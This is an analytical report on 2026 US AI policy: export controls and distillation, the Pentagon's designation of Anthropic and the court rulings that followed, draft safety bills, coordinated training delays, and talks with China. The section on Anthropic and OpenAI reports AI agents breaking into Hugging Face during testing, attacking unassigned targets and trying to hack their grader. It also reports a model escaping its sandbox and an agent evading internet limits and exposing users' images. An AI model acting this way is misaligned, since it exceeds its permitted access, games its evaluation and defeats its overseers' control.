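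The threshold would have become outdated, because Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer operations than the threshold. The rule also would not have stopped distillation, because distillers collect a model's answers rather than its weights.

Published models are a bigger gap. The export regulations do not apply to most technology and software that anyone can obtain and pass on freely. A developer could therefore escape a control on its model weights by publishing them. Publication would help Chinese developers far more than selling them access would. BIS could narrow this exclusion, as it has done for some published encryption software, but a ban on publishing weights would raise the same free speech objections as a ban on downloading them.

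Access to a model is harder to treat as an export than a transfer of its weights. A customer who asks Claude a question receives an answer, while the weights stay on the server. BIS opinions from 2009 and 2014 concluded that providing remote access to computing is not in itself an export, and their reasoning seems to cover renting out a model too. The rule on deemed exports covers only technology and source code, and a foreign employee of Anthropic who only types questions into Claude sees neither.

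The government could reply that some answers, such as instructions for making a weapon, are themselves controlled technology. It can also forbid Americans to support certain foreign weapons programmes and military intelligence services, even when nothing is exported. These arguments could justify blocking particular answers or customers, but they are a much weaker justification for barring every foreigner from a general-purpose model. The June controls ended before any court had considered the point.

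Treating access as an export would help prosecutors pursue distillers. A Chinese company that lied to get around a licence requirement could face criminal charges, with up to 20 years in prison for the people involved, and prosecutors would not have to prove that the model's answers were secret. However, the American developer would be the exporter, and BIS can impose civil penalties on exporters who did not know they were breaking the rules. A developer deceived by false accounts could therefore be liable too. BIS would have little reason to fine a deceived developer, but cautious developers would start checking every customer's nationality.

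### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The second episode began as a contract dispute. Anthropic's terms barred the military from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon demanded the right to use it for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic refused. On 3 March 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk under two statutes that let the Pentagon exclude a supplier from its own systems and its contractors' systems. According to Lawfare, only one earlier use of these powers had been publicly reported.

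Each statute led to a separate lawsuit. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on one of them on 27 August in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). That case concerned Section 3252, a defence procurement law, as well as President Trump's order that all federal agencies stop using Claude, and Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic.

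Lin wrote that an "empty invocation of national security is not a blank check", and found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it and had denied the company a fair hearing beforehand. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memo. It had since conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and argued instead that it could not trust a company that was increasingly hostile in the press. Lin noted that Hegseth had also threatened to declare Anthropic essential to national security and force it to supply Claude. The Pentagon had kept negotiating with the company even after designating it. Neither action was consistent with a real fear of sabotage.

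The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September under the other statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains the two-judge majority's reasoning. The act covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so as to "deny" its use. Anthropic shapes what each new version of Claude will do, and the majority held that the company's good intentions were irrelevant. The majority also found that Hegseth had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views, and that the lack of advance notice caused no harm.

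Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that "manipulate" covers only deliberate, deceptive subversion because the act lists it alongside words such as "sabotage". Otherwise, any supplier that openly enforces its contract could be treated as a security threat. CCIA, a technology trade group that supported Anthropic in court, warns contractors of the same danger in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). Frazier's *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* (2026) argues that the record of Congress's debates also contradicts the majority's reading.

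The rulings do not conflict on the meaning of the statutes. Section 3252 refers to what "an adversary" may do, while the 2018 act refers to "any person", and the appeals court accepted that the narrower wording could lead to a different result. The courts' findings on free speech are much harder to reconcile because, although Lin looked at a wider set of penalties, both courts were judging the motives behind a decision Hegseth made on the same day.

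The rulings differ partly because the appeals court deferred more to the government. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court declined in April to suspend the designation during "an active military conflict", weighing the military's needs against a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". Lin accepted that the government deserves deference on security but examined whether its conduct matched its explanation.

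On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's argument that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. In November, Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) said the full court would probably agree to rehear the case, because it had reversed rulings in the executive's favor in three major cases since 2018. The court does not appear to have decided by early December, so the designation under the 2018 act still stands. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal Lin's ruling.

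### The bill that Anthropic circulated

Two days before the June directive, Anthropic published a framework asking Congress to let the government block or delay releases that pose catastrophic risks, according to Quartz (2026). But the draft bill it later circulated in Congress, which Politico published on 16 October, would make that power hard to use.

*Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that, to suspend a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency or official could suspend a model.

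If Anthropic described the evidence accurately, the June directive would almost certainly have failed this test, because a few minor software flaws that other models could also find do not amount to an imminent billion-dollar risk. The draft would probably not have prevented the Pentagon's designation, because that decision covered what the Pentagon and its contractors could use and did not suspend a model for everyone.

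Safety advocates object that the draft goes too far in the other direction. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to the outside evaluators who test the model. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of Encode AI notes that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

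The word "imminent" could also exclude attacks that are unlikely but very damaging. A 1% chance of a cyberattack that costs $200 billion has an expected cost of $2 billion, twice the draft's threshold for damage, but a judge might still find that such an unlikely attack is not imminent.

Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators would not need a licence, and developers could pay them. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits. The FRONTIER Act would set standards for evaluators and make it easier to block a model. Both bills would override some state AI laws, but Anthropic's draft would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model over catastrophic risks. Anthropic has called the part on state law "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

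Hashim attributes the draft's caution to how the executive branch treated Anthropic. That is plausible after the events of March and June, but a bill designed to prevent a repeat may leave the government unable to stop a model that really is dangerous.

### Limits that answer the objections

Congress can keep much of the speed and reach of a security law while limiting its misuse:

| Objection | Drafting limit |
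|---|---|
| Officials can call almost anything a threat | List the harms, and state how severe and how likely they must be |
| Officials can use the law against American developers | Require a link to a foreign adversary |
| Courts cannot correct mistakes | Let officials act at once, but require a court's approval within days |
| The company cannot answer secret evidence | Give it an unclassified summary, and publish the number and length of orders |
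| The order does more than the threat requires | Make officials explain in writing why specific milder steps would fail |
| Officials can use a temporary order as leverage | Make it expire, and limit any conditions to the original threat |

A short deadline for court approval would address more of these objections than any other single change. Federal judges can issue temporary restraining orders without hearing the other side, but these generally last no more than 14 days unless the judge extends them. Under a similar limit, the June directive would have expired on 26 June unless the government had shown a judge its evidence. The limit would also have to cover export control letters, or the Commerce Department could avoid the court by sending a letter instead.

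A general requirement to consider less intrusive measures does not give developers enough protection. The 2018 act already required Hegseth to consider them, and Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reports that Anthropic's lawyer suggested an obvious one, to stop buying Claude. The majority still accepted a "clean break" because studying each contractor's use of Claude would have taken too long. A better statute would require the Pentagon to try ending its own contract before restricting what other companies could use.

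Requiring a foreign adversary's involvement would have protected Anthropic from the designation, but it would also prevent officials from using the law against an American model that was dangerous in anyone's hands. Congress would need a separate safety law for that, which applied the same tests to American and Chinese models. The Collaboration Act combines the two problems by listing both Chinese distillation and models that evade their developers' control as risks. This is less worrying because the act gives officials no new power to block a model. Companies would invoke the exemption themselves and have to prove their purpose to a judge, who would have no reason to defer to them.

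## Coordinated delay and the American lead

Under the Collaboration Act, American developers could agree to slow down without antitrust liability. Whether they should depends largely on China. Some people think the American lead is too short to risk on a slowdown. Others think the lead is the only time available for making powerful AI safe, and that developers will waste it unless they act together.

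### The case against slowing down

The argument that American developers cannot afford to slow down has three premises:

1. Chinese developers will keep up their present speed if American developers slow down.
2. They are close enough behind to overtake before a slowdown has done much good.
3. It would be worse for China to build the most powerful AI first than for an American company to build it in a hurry.

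The first premise is doubtful because Chinese developers learn from American models, as tilmanr and Schaeffer point out. Suppose every American developer stopped for a year when Chinese models were six months behind. Chinese developers could keep learning from the American models already on sale, so they would catch up after about six months and then have nothing better to copy. They would end the year six months ahead if they could keep their present speed without American help, and three months ahead if they slowed to half that speed. In either case, a pause longer than the American lead would let them overtake.

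The second premise holds for long slowdowns but not for short ones. Published tests show an American lead of about four to eight months. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei of Anthropic as writing that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week pause would use up at most about a quarter of a six-month lead, while a two-year pause would be four times as long as that lead.

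The third premise is most convincing if the main risk is that a hostile government will use powerful AI against other countries. It is much less convincing if the main risk is that people will lose control of the AI, because an uncontrollable system would be dangerous whichever country built it.

### The case for spending the lead

The opposite argument also starts from the American lead:

1. Export controls and defences against distillation keep Chinese developers further behind than they would otherwise be.
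2. American developers can use that time to make their models safer.
3. A developer that slows down alone will lose business to its American competitors, so developers have to slow down together.

Anthropic supports both parts of this argument. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reported in July that the company wanted tighter export controls because distillation was closing the gap. Amodei also backs the three export measures in the annual defence bill, according to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Mowshowitz agrees that the United States has enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions.

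The first premise has fair support. Chinese developers are short of compute, and people close to two of them say American safeguards have slowed their work. Nobody knows how many months this adds to the American lead.

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) defends the second premise on the grounds that today's models give researchers something to study. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when models could not deceive people or act independently in any coherent way, but that an extra year or two of work on alignment (getting AI to behave as its developers intend) could now greatly reduce the risk of a serious failure.

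But a year or two is longer than the lead, even on Amodei's estimate. The lead could give American developers a few months for extra safety work. It could give them two years only if Chinese developers slowed down too, or if American controls became much more effective.

The third premise is the strongest. American developers are usually only a few months apart, so a company that waits is more likely to lose its place to another American company than to a Chinese one. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026), OpenAI makes the same point when it argues that common safety standards would keep more cautious developers from falling behind.

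### Why one developer's restraint achieves little

Training more slowly uses up the American lead, but delaying a new model's general release may extend it. Just Security reports that Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, is studying whether staged releases, which give only trusted partners access at first, could restore part of the lead.

The difficulty is that a rival can distil whichever comparable model opens first.

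Suppose three American developers finish comparable models in months 0, 1 and 2, and a Chinese rival needs four months after the first open release to match them. The rival then catches up in

month = first open release + 4,

unless it would get there sooner by itself. The last column of the table assumes that it would do so by month 6.

| Who waits until month 3 | First open release | Rival catches up by distilling | Rival catches up if it could get there alone by month 6 |
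|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Month 0 | Month 4 | Month 4 |
| Only the first developer | Month 1 | Month 5 | Month 5 |
| The first two | Month 2 | Month 6 | Month 6 |
| All three | Month 3 | Month 7 | Month 6 |

If the first developer waits alone, it gives up three months of sales and delays the rival by one month. If the developers all wait, they delay a rival that depends on distillation by three months. If the rival could catch up by month 6 without distillation, the joint wait delays it by only two months, and the third developer's wait adds nothing.

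The joint wait also affects the developers unequally. The first waits three months, the second two and the third only one, so the first loses its whole head start over the others. It could keep that head start if the three released their models in months 3, 4 and 5 instead. This would not delay the rival any further, since only the first release matters to it, but customers would wait longer for the other two models. The schedule would also look more like an agreement to divide up a market.

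The result depends most on how well the rival can do without American models. Distillation seems to be an important shortcut for Chinese developers, but most of their work doesn't involve it. The smaller gain in the last column is therefore probably closer to what a real delay would achieve.

The four months may also change. While the American models are closed, the rival can train a better base model and prepare its prompts. If this cut the time it needed to two months, it would catch up in month 5 even after a joint delay. Good defences against distillation lengthen that time. If they raised it to six months, the rival would take until month 6 even without a delay, and delaying would gain nothing against a rival that could reach the same point by then on its own.

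The example also assumes that every developer waits. If a fourth developer opened a comparable model in month 1, or there was a leak through a trusted partner that month, the rival would be back at month 5. But the first developer could achieve much more by waiting alone if its model were clearly better than the others.

Even in the best case, the rival's model arrives four months after the public release, as it would without the delay. The gain comes before the release, when partners have the model and the rival does not. A staged release is therefore worth little if the partners do not use that time to fix weaknesses in their software.

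### What Anthropic and OpenAI have done

Amodei's September essay gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since the summer because AI systems were helping to build their successors, a process known as recursive self-improvement. The second was that OpenAI agents had broken into Hugging Face during testing. The agents worked as a group, attacked targets nobody had told them to attack, and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

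Amodei proposed three steps, which developers and governments could take in any order:

- Each company gives outside evaluators roughly the same access as its employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety promises.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
- Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the others comply.

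Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on 30 November, the company's chief executive outlined a law that would require several of these practices. He still rejected a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

The second essay also described how Anthropic, acting alone, had delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. The company will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it to improve later models.

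*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI also paused frontier training, in August, because an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment where developers test models. OpenAI later disclosed that it had paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models again in September, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage. 凤凰网, citing TechCrunch, links the September pause to several incidents, including one in which an agent got around limits on its internet access and exposed users' images.

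OpenAI's leaders have said since September that the company cannot solve the problem alone. Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *An Alien Mind* that its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued that OpenAI would hold back by itself when necessary but that safety standards need international enforcement. Sam Altman told staff that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its competitors. Siddiqui (2026) notes in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the company was then so short of compute that it had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription. A pause in training would have eased that shortage, so a court might find it hard to separate the safety reasons for a pause from the business reasons.

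OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day as Amodei's second essay. The company wants to keep building more capable AI but limit how far superintelligence (AI much more capable than people) may exceed human abilities. Developers would raise the limit as they became more confident in their safeguards.

One measure that OpenAI suggests for these limits is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. It is calculated from the average training loss per token:

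perplexity = e^(average loss).

A model with a perplexity of 3 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens. Perplexity would be a poor basis for an agreement between companies. Pachocki concedes that it is hard to compare across developers and that it misses much of what models gain from reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's figures come from its private code, so outsiders cannot check them.

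OpenAI's proposal is also much less specific than Amodei's about who would enforce it. Parekh (2026) points out in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that the proposal includes no role for government, no waiting period and no enforcement.

### How much time these measures gain

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI progress, estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). The effect is small because Anthropic would continue its other research in the meantime. Lifland thinks the group's model slightly underestimates this effect.

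Waiting before using a new model for research gains more, because it slows the process by which each model helps to build the next:

| Waiting period | AI can fully automate AI research | AI can automate nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks later | About 4 weeks later |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months later | About 3.5 to 5 months later |

The estimates in the second row are based on the generous assumption that the longer wait would begin in January 2027 and apply to every improvement, however small. All the estimates are medians of forecasts that vary widely, and they come from a model of a process that has barely begun. They are more useful for comparing the measures than for predicting dates.

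Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial", which is compatible with Lifland's estimate. A company that waits six weeks can lose its place among competitors that are only a few months apart, even if the wait has little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. The estimate leaves out Anthropic's reasons for waiting. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to protect its weights from theft, that could matter more than two or three days of slower progress.

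The longer waiting period's delay of 3.5 to 5 months would use up most of a six-month lead if only American companies had to follow it and Chinese developers did not slow down at all. Lifland nevertheless wants a longer wait, because the AI Futures Project expects that making superintelligence safe will take many years.

### A rule for every American developer

A law could impose the same delay on all American developers, and they could obey it without an antitrust exemption. It would also bind companies that refused to join a private agreement, which matters because a single early release can undo most of the benefit, as the example shows.

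A law would also take the decision away from companies that have a stake in it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic was ahead of OpenAI when Amodei called for a slowdown, and a leading company has an interest in keeping its rivals behind.

Amodei now wants a government agency that could block internal training runs as well as public releases. Parekh compares this to a licence to train. Amodei's proposal goes well beyond the draft bill that Anthropic circulated in October, which would have let the government suspend a model only if a court found an imminent risk.

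Supporters of a law disagree about what it should limit. In September, Amodei suggested either capping the compute that companies use for research into new capabilities or banning models that reach certain capabilities without matching safeguards. He now prefers the ban, because a company can earn permission to proceed by making its models safer. Lifland prefers the cap. A cap would be easier to enforce because officials can count chips and hours. They do not yet have a reliable way to judge whether safeguards are good enough, so companies would dispute each decision under a ban. However, a cap would slow careful and careless companies equally.

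The AI Futures Project thinks the US government could already require companies to slow down with almost no preparation. The political obstacles are greater. Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027, but a bill would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto, and he rejected the September calls for regulation. The heads of the leading companies have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Amodei says encourages steps similar to embedded evaluators. The accord could help outsiders check a slowdown, but it does not oblige anyone to slow down.

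A domestic law would address the race between American companies better than a private agreement would. It would not restrain Chinese developers, so any delay it imposes should either be short enough to fit within the American lead or allow American companies to speed up again if China catches up.

### An agreement with China

The United States would need an agreement with China to slow AI development for several years without being overtaken. Trump and Xi Jinping did not come close to one in their 2026 talks. After their September summit, the two countries planned a dialogue on AI and a hotline for reporting incidents. A hotline could stop one government from mistaking a runaway AI agent for a deliberate attack, but it would not limit the AI systems either country builds.

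The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November, but neither government promised to slow its developers down. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" without giving details, while the Chinese account said AI should always remain under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two leaders had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) notes that no written statement from the talks included that agreement.

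Chinese critics see the American calls for a slowdown as a trap. *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu (虎嗅网), argues that a country that slows down while it is behind will never catch up. It describes international standards and outside audits as ways of turning the leaders' market position into law. The commentary is not official policy, but its objection applies directly to Amodei's plan for China to cooperate on safety while the United States keeps its chip controls.

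Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, also expects China to refuse any agreement that leaves it permanently in second place. Salib wants the United States to threaten to throttle China's AI development in order to obtain a deal that restrains both countries. The United States would then bargain with its chip controls, and the President would need the power to relax them as well as tighten them. The AI Overwatch Act's temporary ban on sales of the most advanced chips would make the threat more believable but leave the President with less to offer.

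Lifland would instead begin by pausing American AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious. If China still insisted on racing, American developers would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the government tried to slow China down. The pause could use up the American lead before China agreed to anything. A fixed end date would limit that loss but weaken the signal.

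Each side would also need to check that the other was keeping its promises. Satellites can help verify a limit on compute, as Epoch AI's study of Huawei's data centre showed, but they cannot show whether a company is using a new model to design the next one. A waiting period would therefore need inspectors inside Chinese companies, and China would expect the same access to American ones.

China would be most likely to accept terms that cap AI capability at the same level for both countries. Chinese developers could then reach the cap in their own time, and the United States would have to let them catch up. That concession would be reasonable if the main danger is losing control of AI, but not if it is China having AI as powerful as America's.
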